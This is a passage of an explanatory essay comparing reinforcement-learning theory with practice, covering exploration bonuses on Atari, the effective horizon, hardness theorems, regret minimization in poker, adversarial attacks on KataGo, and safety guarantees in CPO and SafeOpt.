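Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested whether the bonuses or other improvements explained this progress. They added each bonus to the same learner, Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN, and compared it with plain ε-greedy exploration on 60 Atari games. They also tested noisy networks, which explore by adding random noise to the network's weights. These are some of the scores after 50 million training frames:

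| Game | ε-greedy | RND | Pseudo-counts | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 | 2,493 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 | 904 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 | 4,433 |
| Robotank | 62 | 62 | 5 | 64 |
| Asterix | 5,722 | 6,489 | 4,959 | 13,982 |

Exploration bonuses helped greatly on Montezuma's Revenge. On the six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, they did no better than ε-greedy, and on Gravitar ε-greedy was significantly better. Across all 60 games, losses on some roughly canceled the gains on a few others. Only noisy networks gave a consistent improvement.

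Retuning two of the bonuses on five other games changed little, which suggests that the result was not due to researchers' usual practice of tuning bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge. Extending the runs to a billion frames did not help on the hard games either, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may already provide part of the bonus's benefit, since it replays rare but informative moves more often.

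Random exploration may also do well on Atari because, as *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) observes, small rewards in many of the games always lie on the path to the best policy. Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019), in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, include a test called "deep sea" in which the small rewards instead lead away from the best policy. The learner descends a grid of N rows and gets a reward of 1 only if it moves right at every step, but each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N. A random learner succeeds with probability 2⁻ᴺ, or about one in a million at N = 20. DQN failed as the grid grew, whereas Bootstrapped DQN, which keeps several value estimates and uses their disagreement to explore, scaled well up to N = 50. Random exploration therefore does need exponentially many attempts in problems of this kind.

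### 155 environments with exact tables

A sample-complexity bound usually depends on quantities that nobody can compute for a real benchmark, sometimes including the number of states. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) took 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen benchmark and 33 small grid worlds, made them deterministic, shortened many of them, and listed every state, tens of millions in some cases. They then calculated the bounds exactly and compared them with the number of steps PPO and DQN needed to find an optimal policy. PPO succeeded within five million steps in 95 of the 155 environments, and DQN in 117.

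The correlations in the table below show how well each bound ranked the environments that the algorithm solved. The last column gives the factor by which each bound typically differed from PPO's actual sample complexity.

| Bound based on | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible action sequences | 0.24 | 0.15 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Time for random play to try everything | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6 × 10⁶ |
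| Number of states, with optimistic exploration | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 |
| Rewards within a limited planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 1 × 10⁵ |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 |

Of the four earlier bounds, only the one with a planning window ranked the environments fairly well, but its values were far too large. The worst-case bound was 63% accurate at predicting whether PPO would succeed at all, compared with 61% for guessing "yes" every time.

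The effective horizon came out of a surprising observation. Suppose a learner knew the exact Q-function of a policy that moves completely at random, and then always took the action with the highest value. In the column, with γ = 0.9, the random policy's values for moving down from the three cells are 0.34, 0.60 and 1, and for moving up they are 0, 0.15 and 0.34. These are not the optimal values, but they favor down in every cell, which is the best policy. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same in about two-thirds of their environments:

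| Is acting greedily on the random policy's values optimal? | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the environments with this property and 29% of those without it.

The property fails when the best action is best only if the learner makes the right choices afterward. Suppose one action gives a certain reward of 0.4, and another gives 1 if the learner then makes two correct binary choices, and 0 otherwise. A random policy gets both choices right a quarter of the time, so the second action's estimated value is 0.25 and it ranks below the first. If the learner plans the first choice and assumes random play only for the second, the estimate rises to 0.5 and the ranking is correct.

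An algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy) puts this into practice. At each step of the episode, it tries every sequence of k actions m times, acting at random afterward until the episode ends, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average return. With A actions and episodes of T steps, this takes T²Aᵏm steps in total, or T²Aᴴ, where H = k + log_A m. The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. It includes m because the random policy's values may rank the actions correctly but differ so little that telling them apart takes many samples. For example, if only one sequence of 50 actions earns any reward, random play almost never finds it, and H is about as large as T.

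For the first 50 steps of Freeway, which has three actions, H is at most 10.2. This gives a bound of about 180 million steps, compared with 10²⁵ in the worst case. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

The theorem covers only GORP, though, and the link to PPO and DQN is mainly a correlation. Calculating H requires the full table of states, so a practitioner can't use it to decide whether a new problem is worth attempting. The environments were also short, with at most 200 steps. On seven full-length Atari games, where H can't be computed, GORP beat both PPO and DQN on two and one of them on three more.

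### Adding randomness and a network

GORP memorizes a sequence of actions, which is useless when the same actions can lead to different states. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added randomness to the 155 environments by giving the previous action a 25% chance of repeating at each step. Acting greedily on the random policy's values was still enough to approximately solve more than half of them.

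SQIRL, which replaced GORP, explores at random, trains a network to predict the returns, and then plans a few steps ahead with further rounds of fitting. Its sample complexity is exponential only in a version of the effective horizon. The proof allows any function approximator that predicts well on data like its training data, which neural networks usually do. Proofs for optimistic exploration require much stronger structural assumptions, because the exploration bonus changes the data the network learns from, and the network in turn changes the bonus.

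PPO solved 96 of the random environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of those that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. It had an advantage in tuning, because Laidlaw and colleagues searched for its best settings in each environment and adjusted PPO and DQN only slightly. Even so, SQIRL, the algorithm in their theorem, explores randomly, uses a neural network and solves many of the same problems as PPO and DQN.

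### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Practitioners can also make exploration easier by adding rewards for progress. A careless addition can change which policy is best, for instance by paying the learner to go round in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this can't happen if the extra reward for moving from s to s′ has the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, is any function of the state that is zero once the episode ends. Over an episode, each +γΦ cancels the −Φ at the next step, and only −Φ(starting state) remains. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the optimal policy stays optimal.

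The theorem does not cover how quickly a learner will find that policy. In the column, suppose Φ is the true value of each cell: 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Every move down then earns 0 and every move up loses at least 0.17, so the learner sees each mistake at once. Suppose instead that Φ is 10 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere. Going up from cell 2 earns 9 immediately, and the learner loses 10 only when it leaves cell 1. Moving down is still optimal, as the theorem guarantees for both potentials, but a learner that has not yet discovered the later loss will head for the top.

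Laidlaw and colleagues tested 77 versions of their grid worlds with shaped rewards. The effective horizon's predictions of how shaping would change the number of steps correlated with the actual change at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For the planning-window bound, the correlations were 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN. Predicting no change gave a smaller absolute error than either. Theory can guarantee that shaping does not harm the optimum, but it is still poor at predicting whether shaping will help.

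### One function too many

Bounds for large problems replace the number of states with the complexity of a function class, the set of value functions the learner can represent. A natural assumption is realizability, which means the class contains the true Q*. Many proofs need a stronger assumption, Bellman completeness, which means that applying Bellman's equation once to any function in the class gives a result that is also in the class.

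A problem with two states and no choices shows the difference. State 1 leads to state 2 with no reward, state 2 leads to the end with a reward of 1, and there is no discounting. A value function is a pair (a, b), where a is the value of state 1 and b is the value of state 2. The true value function is (1, 1), and one application of Bellman's equation turns (a, b) into (b, 1).

- The class {(1, 1)} is realizable and complete, because (1, 1) turns into itself.
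- Adding (0, 0) breaks completeness, because (0, 0) turns into (0, 1), which is not in the class. The class is still realizable.
- Adding (0, 1) as well restores completeness, because (0, 1) turns into (1, 1).

With the broken class, a learner can get stuck at (0, 0) even though the class contains the right answer. If it starts there, its next target is (0, 1), but it has to pick the closest function in the class. When most of its data come from state 1, that function is (0, 0) again.

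Gene Li, in *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, argues that assuming completeness puts theory at odds with practice. Practitioners expect a bigger network to be at least as good as a smaller one, but adding even one function to a class can break completeness. Realizability doesn't have this problem, since enlarging a class never removes the true function from it. It is also unclear whether completeness holds even approximately outside simple linear problems.

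It is also unclear whether learners need completeness. Theorists have shown that realizability and good data coverage are not enough when a learner can only use a fixed dataset. They have also found an efficient algorithm that does not need completeness when the learner can restart from any state it has already seen. Gene Li lists the question as open for ordinary online learning.

### Hardness theorems and their premises

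An impossibility result is also a guarantee, namely that every algorithm will need at least a certain amount of data or computation on some problem in a class. The worst-case bound for Freeway was one such result, and PPO beat it by a factor of about 10¹⁹ because Freeway is not the hardest 50-step game.

Some of these theorems apply even to problems that look easy. *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhry and Ren's notes on a lecture by Sham Kakade, describes two from 2021 in which Q* is exactly linear in d features that the learner knows. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved that the learner may still need a number of samples exponential in the smaller of d and the episode length H. Wang, Wang and Kakade proved that this remains true when the best action's value exceeds every other action's by a fixed margin.

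The second proof uses a game with one special action among exponentially many. Until the learner takes that action, it can get a clue about it only at the last step, and each step has at least a one-in-four chance of ending the game first. The chance of lasting 50 steps is at most 0.75⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million. Unlimited computing power would not help, because the learner lacks the information. An efficient algorithm does exist if the learner has a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

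Related hardness appears in experiments with fixed datasets. Chaudhry and Ren describe tests in which researchers estimated a policy's value using features from a network already trained to evaluate that policy. The estimates became much worse when they added data from a random policy, even when it made up half the dataset.

Other hardness results are about computing time. If both V* and Q* are linear and there are only a few actions, a polynomial number of samples is enough, but the learner still has to compute a policy from them. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Kane, Liu and colleagues, showed how to convert a logic formula into such a problem, so a fast learning algorithm could also solve the formula quickly. A follow-up, *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023), showed that learning takes exponential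 time under the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time even for algorithms that use randomness.

In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The randomized version of the hypothesis is also false, because a randomized algorithm doesn't have to use randomness.

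| Result for linear value functions | Unproved assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially many samples (2021) | None | Stands |
| No polynomial-time algorithm (2022) | NP ≠ RP | Stands if the assumption is true |
| Exponential time (2023) | Randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lost its support |

NP ≠ RP is the weaker assumption that randomized polynomial-time algorithms can't solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The refutation leaves it open, because a running time such as 2^√n is less than exponential but still outgrows every polynomial. The refutation removes the reason for believing that these learning problems take fully exponential time, but it doesn't prove that they are easy.

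### The four questions for exploration

Deep reinforcement learning does not meet the premises of the optimistic algorithms, which need a table and many visits to every relevant entry. Practitioners also can't rely on Bellman completeness, which they can't easily check and may break by enlarging a network. The premises of reward shaping are much easier to meet, because any potential function works. SQIRL's premises also seem to hold in many benchmarks.

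Few practitioners use R-MAX or its descendants. Some use exploration bonuses inspired by them, but most rely on random exploration, which has only very weak worst-case guarantees.

Bonuses have not made exploration efficient across Atari as a whole. Random exploration needs exponentially many samples in purpose-built tests like deep sea, but not in most Atari games.

Researchers knew from the start that visit counts don't work on large problems. They were slower to notice that the replacements helped mainly on one game, because they tuned and compared them on that game. The failure of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was much easier to trace, because the affected theorems state it as an assumption.

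## Self-play and convergence to equilibrium

The guarantees discussed so far concern a learner in an environment that stays the same. An opponent can adapt, so a winning policy may later lose. Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, training against copies of themselves. In two-player games such as poker, theorists have proved that some forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Go programs use self-play without such a proof, and an adversarial program that loses to amateurs has beaten one of the strongest.

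### What the best opponent could win

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3.

A strategy's exploitability is how far its average score falls below the game's equilibrium value when it faces the strongest opponent against it. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and the equilibrium value is 0, a player who chooses rock half the time and each other move a quarter of the time has an exploitability of 0.25, because they lose an average of 0.25 per game to someone who always plays paper.

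Results against ordinary opponents may not show how exploitable a strategy is. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy and never loses to opponents who play only rock and scissors, yet its exploitability is 1, the highest possible.

### Cycles that average out

Suppose two players take turns switching to the move that beats the other's last one.

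| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | Player 2 |
| 2 | Scissors | Paper | Player 1 |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock | Player 2 |
| 4 | Paper | Rock | Player 1 |
| 5 | Paper | Scissors | Player 2 |
| 6 | Rock | Scissors | Player 1 |

Round 7 is the same as round 1. Both players are completely predictable in every round, so their current strategies have an exploitability of 1. But over the cycle each player plays every move twice, so their average strategies are exactly the equilibrium.

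This works because neither player has any regret. Each won three rounds and lost three, and any fixed move would also have broken even. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) states the general result. If both players in a zero-sum game have an average regret below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the pair of average strategies. This follows from adding the two average regrets. The players' actual winnings cancel, leaving the most that player 1 could win against player 2's average strategy, minus the least that player 1's average strategy could win against any opponent. That gap is below 2ε, and neither player can gain more than the gap by deviating.

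When players cycle without low regret, their average play may not be an equilibrium. If rock's win over scissors pays 2 instead of 1, the players above go through the same cycle and still average 1/3 on each move, but the equilibrium is now 1/4 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/4 scissors. Both players have regret, because always playing rock would have earned 1/3 per round.

### Regret at every decision

A poker strategy covers every hand and every sequence of bets, so there are far too many strategies to track the regret for each. Zinkevich and colleagues solved this with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which tracks regret separately at each information set, a group of situations that a player can't tell apart because they differ only in hidden cards.

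Regret can be calculated by hand in a three-card poker game. Each player stakes 1 and gets one card from a jack, a queen and a king. Player 1 has the queen and passes, and player 2 bets 1. If player 1 folds, it loses 1. If it calls, it wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king. Suppose player 2 always bets with the king and bets half the time with the jack. Player 2 then has the king for two-thirds of these bets, so calling loses 2/3 on average, which is better than folding. If player 1 currently calls half the time, it loses 5/6 on average, and its regret for not always calling is 5/6 − 2/3 = 1/6.

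CFR multiplies this regret by the probability that the deal and player 2's choices lead to this decision, which is 1/4, and adds the result to a running total for "call". It leaves out the probability of player 1's own earlier pass, so it can learn what to do after a pass even if player 1 rarely passes. In the next round of self-play, it chooses each action in proportion to that action's total regret, counting negative totals as zero, so here it would always call. Player 2 would then do better by not bluffing, and the strategies would keep shifting while their averages approached an equilibrium.

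Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at all its information sets. After T rounds, the average regret is at most

(range of payoffs) × (number of information sets) × √(number of actions) / √T

For ordinary rock-paper-scissors, this guarantees an average regret of 0.01 after 120,000 rounds, but the bound is much too loose for poker. The team grouped similar hands to shrink two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, to about 57 million information sets, and ran two billion rounds. Even after that many rounds, the general bound allows a regret over a thousand times the range of payoffs. The team proved a tighter bound for poker and also measured the strategy's exploitability directly. It was 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, whereas a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths.

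That figure applied only to the simplified game. An opponent who noticed differences between the grouped hands might have won much more.

### A poker game solved and checked

*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) removed this limitation by solving the full two-player game, which has about 14 trillion information sets even after merging equivalent ones. It used a variant of CFR called CFR+. In ordinary CFR, if an action has a total regret of −100, the program doesn't play it again until that total rises above zero. CFR+ never lets a total fall below zero, so the program plays the action again as soon as it becomes useful. The computation took 1,579 rounds over 68.5 days on 200 machines.

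The team then calculated that the strategy's exploitability in the full game was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per game. They had set a threshold of 1, based on someone who plays perfectly against the strategy for 12 hours a day over 70 years, a total of 61 million games. That person would still have at least a one-in-20 chance of being behind at the end because of bad luck.

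The CFR theorem covers the average strategy, but Bowling and colleagues published the current one, because they had observed that its exploitability also approached zero in CFR+. They computed an average too, found that it was more exploitable, and discarded it. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, proved a regret bound for the new update rule, but they describe the bound as only "a hint" toward explaining the rule's success. Using the current strategy doesn't weaken the result, because exploitability is calculated against the best possible opponent and doesn't depend on how the team found the strategy.

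### Six players at the table

Pluribus, a program from 2019, learned six-player no-limit poker by self-play with a form of CFR. Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker* states that Pluribus's algorithms are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in a game like this.

Even an equilibrium would offer less protection with six players. Facebook AI illustrates this with a game in which players choose positions on a ring and want to be far from one another. Any equal spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If one player takes the 0° position from one equilibrium and another takes the 10° position from a different one, they end up close together, although each has followed an equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, players can safely follow different equilibria, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least the value of the game whatever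 the opponent does.

The designers therefore aimed to beat human professionals in practice, and they succeeded. According to Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em*, Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per game in one test, which is a very high rate, and 32 in another, in which a professional faced five copies of the program. The professionals had time to study its play and adapt, which makes this a better test than a short match. But the results put no limit on how much Pluribus could lose to a program trained specifically to beat it, or to several players working together.

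### Self-play in Go

Go is a two-player zero-sum game with no hidden information, so a perfect strategy exists. But the game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for anyone to compute that strategy or the exploitability of a Go program.

According to Dean (2026) in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, AlphaGo's value network would ideally have estimated the chance of winning against the strongest possible opponent. No data existed for that, so AlphaGo's designers trained the network on 30 million games that AlphaGo's policy played against itself. The network therefore learned to predict who wins when both sides play like AlphaGo, and its estimates provide little information about games against opponents who play very differently.

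Theorists have proved that idealized forms of self-play converge to equilibrium. In the oldest form, each player makes the best reply to the opponent's average play so far. Go programs don't compute exact best replies or average strategies, and simpler forms of self-play can cycle in games like rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers expected cycling to matter less at high levels of Go, where a player who beats strong opponents should also beat weak ones. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, Plaat (2026) credits the field's best-known successes to experiment and engineering and describes a comprehensive theory as future work.

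### Beating KataGo without playing well

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this expectation on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search similar to AlphaGo's. The team kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary could use KataGo's network to evaluate positions but had no access to its weights.

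The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The team then blocked this trick and trained another adversary, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training had. This adversary got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group.

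| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Ring adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but not enough to make it a practical defense. KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move, and searching ten million takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

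Human amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so even a very strong player can be part of a rock-paper-scissors cycle. In the games it lost to the adversary, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before it.

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer. The researcher won over 90% of their games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. In normal play, KataGo has the advantage. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in a match with a two-stone head start. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, says few people in the Go world had expected a human win even with that help.

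### Three attempts at a defense

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with ring-shaped groups. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two of their own by training new adversaries against each.

For the first of their own defenses, they repeatedly trained KataGo against new adversaries, alternating between attack and defense for nine rounds. For the second, they trained a new Go program with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, instead of KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches. The table combines their results with one from *Beyond the Board* (2024), an article on the same experiments.

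| Defense | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, final-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
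| Nine rounds | Ring, new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones as if it could recapture one, but a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented the recapture.

The defenses did make KataGo harder to beat. The new adversary against the nine-round version almost never won once KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. But the defenses worked best against attacks KataGo had already seen. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, with changes in shape or size that make little difference to a human defender.

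The transformer result shows that convolutional networks are not the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that always faces an equally strong copy of itself may never explore the positions that would reveal its mistake. They didn't test this directly, and the cause could be a more general problem with deep learning. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents or using methods that approximate an equilibrium more directly.

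KataGo's main training run switched to transformers in August 2026, and nobody appears to have published an attack on these newer networks. A successful attack puts a lower limit on a program's exploitability, but a failed one would not show that the networks are safe, because it sets no upper limit. Bowling and colleagues could calculate the upper limit for their poker strategy because they could work out the best possible reply to it.

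### Why ratings missed the weakness

A rating summarizes results against the opponents a program has met. Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against each of 999 ordinary opponents and 3% against one adversary. If it plays them all equally often, its overall win rate is still 98.9%, even though its worst-case win rate is 3%.

KataGo's ratings were even less likely to reveal the problem, because they come from games between its own networks. According to the KataGo training site, this may inflate the ratings slightly, and the games mix different networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. But if all the networks misjudge ring-shaped groups, none will be able to exploit the mistake in the others.

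### The four questions for self-play

Two-player poker programs can meet the premises of the CFR theorem if the game is small enough to store a regret for every action at every information set. The theorem does not apply to the game Pluribus played, which had more than two players. Go is a two-player game, but its programs use neural networks and have no guarantee of low regret.

Poker researchers used CFR and its variants, although the 2015 solution replaced the average strategy with the current one. Go developers rely on a simpler form of self-play.

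Bowling and colleagues confirmed that their strategy for limit hold'em was very close to equilibrium. Wang and colleagues showed that KataGo was far from equilibrium, at least with the amounts of search they tested. Pluribus beat professionals, but those wins don't show whether its strategy was close to equilibrium.

KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals practiced with it and used it to analyze games. Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before they trained an adversary to look for them.

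## Constraint and safety guarantees during learning

A learner can cause damage before it has a good policy, and so can a policy that earns a high reward. Some theorems therefore limit harm directly. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) limits the expected harm from every policy in a training run. SafeOpt limits which settings a tuning program may try on a physical system. A shield blocks dangerous actions just before the learner takes them. All three have proofs, each relying on a different kind of advance knowledge.

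### A limit on expected cost

CPO assigns a cost to each move in a Markov decision process and limits the expected discounted total. If the top end of the column is a cliff, going over it could cost 1 and every other move 0. A limit of 0.1 then allows roughly one fall in ten episodes. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can meet it and still cause rare disasters. With a limit of 25, a policy is acceptable if nine in every ten episodes cost nothing and the other costs 250.

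CPO extends TRPO's bound from rewards to costs. Like TRPO, it estimates how a new policy will do from the states that the old policy visited. *Constrained Policy Optimization* proves that if this estimate is within the limit, the true cost J_C satisfies

J_C(new) ≤ limit + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the largest average KL divergence that one update may cause, and ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. Unlike TRPO's bound, this one uses the average divergence, so it depends on the same quantity that the program limits.

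The bound is still far too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by about 1,400. If each move costs between 0 and 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. Reducing the guaranteed excess to 1 would require a δ of about 5 billionths, two million times smaller.

The paper also derives an update that would keep every policy within the limit and never lower the reward, if the first policy is within the limit. This update leaves a margin for the largest possible error in the estimates. At discount factors close to 1, that margin makes the steps too small, so CPO drops it.

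The program then approximates the reward and the cost as linear and estimates both from samples. It guards against the resulting errors by shortening any step that would break the limit according to its samples. If a policy is so far over the limit that no step of the permitted size seems able to bring it back, the next update ignores reward and only lowers the cost. The program can also add a learned prediction of future trouble to the cost as a safety margin. These measures make violations less likely, but they don't restore the guarantee.

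### CPO against simpler methods

In the paper's experiments, simulated robots had to run in circles without leaving a safe zone, or gather apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit. Subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward worked much less well. A four-legged robot on one task incurred huge costs with a multiplier of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a multiplier of 5.

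After each round, Lagrangian methods raise the multiplier if the cost was over the limit and lower it if the cost was under. This is easy to add to PPO, but the correction comes late. The multiplier is small when a robot first learns to run fast enough to be dangerous, and it may still be large after the danger has passed. At best, the theory covers the policy these methods converge to, not the policies used during training.

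OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) provided a shared set of simulated tasks for comparing such methods. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei used it to test CPO alongside Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. Achiam had been the lead author of the CPO paper. CPO failed to meet its cost limits, and the simpler Lagrangian methods did as well or better.

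Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization*, ran a similar comparison and got the same result. They report that CPO missed the limit "in all four tasks", although they list five, and blame approximation errors. CPO also earned the highest reward on two tasks, perhaps partly because it exceeded the limit. Xuan and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their finding agrees with that of CPO's own lead author. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, the successor to Safety Gym, also warn that CPO's approximations can produce bad updates.

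In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) retested CPO along with PPO-Lagrangian and their own method, CSPO, which corrects violations faster. The table gives average costs near the end of training on seven of their tasks, where the cost limit was 25.

| Task | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 19.6 | 24.3 | 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 18.3 | 25.5 | 18.0 |
| Hopper | 28.1 | 22.6 | 7.1 |
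| Car, pressing buttons | 33.3 | 25.8 | 23.4 |
| Car, reaching goals | 27.4 | 26.8 | 24.0 |
| Point robot, pressing buttons | 25.0 | 24.1 | 24.4 |
| Point robot, reaching goals | 26.9 | 22.0 | 23.7 |

CPO was less reliable than PPO-Lagrangian, even though only CPO has a guarantee for every step. CPO exceeded the limit on four tasks, once by a third, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on three, never by more than 1.8.

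Final costs also don't show how often a method exceeded the limit during training. On the last task in the table, PPO-Lagrangian finished under the limit, but its average cost exceeded it in about 112 of the run's 500 epochs. CSPO's average cost exceeded it in about 66. A robot learning in the real world would have caused damage during those epochs, before it became safe.

Researchers continue to prove such guarantees. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) prove that even when reward and safety conflict, each of their updates increases the reward and reduces a measure of risk. The theorem assumes exact gradients, smooth objectives and a small enough step. Their program, however, estimates the gradients from samples and leaves out the discount weights that the exact gradients require. Nota and Thomas found the same omission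 throughout a popular software library, though Hao and colleagues disclose theirs.

### How SafeOpt decides what is safe to try

Engineers often have to tune a machine while it is running. SafeOpt (2015) searches for the best setting without trying any that perform below a safety threshold. Researchers have used it and its variants to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation.

SafeOpt starts from a few settings the engineer knows are safe. It builds a statistical model from its noisy measurements that estimates each setting's performance as μ, with uncertainty σ. The true performance should lie between μ − βσ and μ + βσ. UCB1 uses the upper end of such a range to find promising arms, whereas SafeOpt also uses the lower end to decide which settings are safe.

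Suppose the safety threshold is 0, and a setting already known to be safe has an estimated performance of 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.1. SafeOpt also needs a limit on how fast performance can change between neighboring settings, called a Lipschitz constant, which we set to 2 per unit of distance. With β = 2, the lower end of the confidence interval is 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.6, so SafeOpt may try any setting within a distance of 0.3. With β = 5, the lower end is 0.3 and the distance shrinks to 0.15. With β = 8, the lower end is 0 and the safe set can't grow from this setting.

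The guarantee therefore depends on β. Measurements at a few settings can't rule out a deep dip somewhere between them, so the proof has to assume that the performance function isn't too complicated. It measures complexity by the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which is larger for functions that vary more rapidly. In a recent version of the proof,

β = B + a term for noise and the permitted chance of failure

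where B is an upper bound on the norm. If the norm is 10, β has to be more than 10.

### A constant of 2

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that every implementation they knew of had replaced the proved value of the factor β with a rule of thumb, such as 2, 3 or 4. Older proved values were so conservative that they could stop the search altogether, but using a smaller constant voids the guarantee.

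To measure the effect, they simulated 10,000 SafeOpt runs on a function with a norm of 10, starting each run from a random safe setting.

| How the program set β | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Constant of 2 | 2,862 |
| Proved factor, correct norm | 0 |
| Proved factor, norm wrongly set to 2.5 | 1,338 |

With the correct norm, the theorem allowed failures in at most 1% of runs, and none failed. With the wrong norm, 13% of runs failed under the same formula. All three rates come from a single function, so they don't show how often SafeOpt fails in general. In a broader test with 100 functions, the range with β = 2 failed to contain the whole function for about 27% of data sets, and this rate varied widely between functions.

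Finding a good constant by experiment risks failed trials, and SafeOpt is meant for systems where even one is unacceptable. The proved factor requires the norm, which engineers have no practical way to work out. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, present the same results to control engineers. They conclude that nobody can currently ensure SafeOpt's safety in practice while it depends on the norm. A very high guess at the norm makes β so large that the search gets stuck.

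### A repair with different premises

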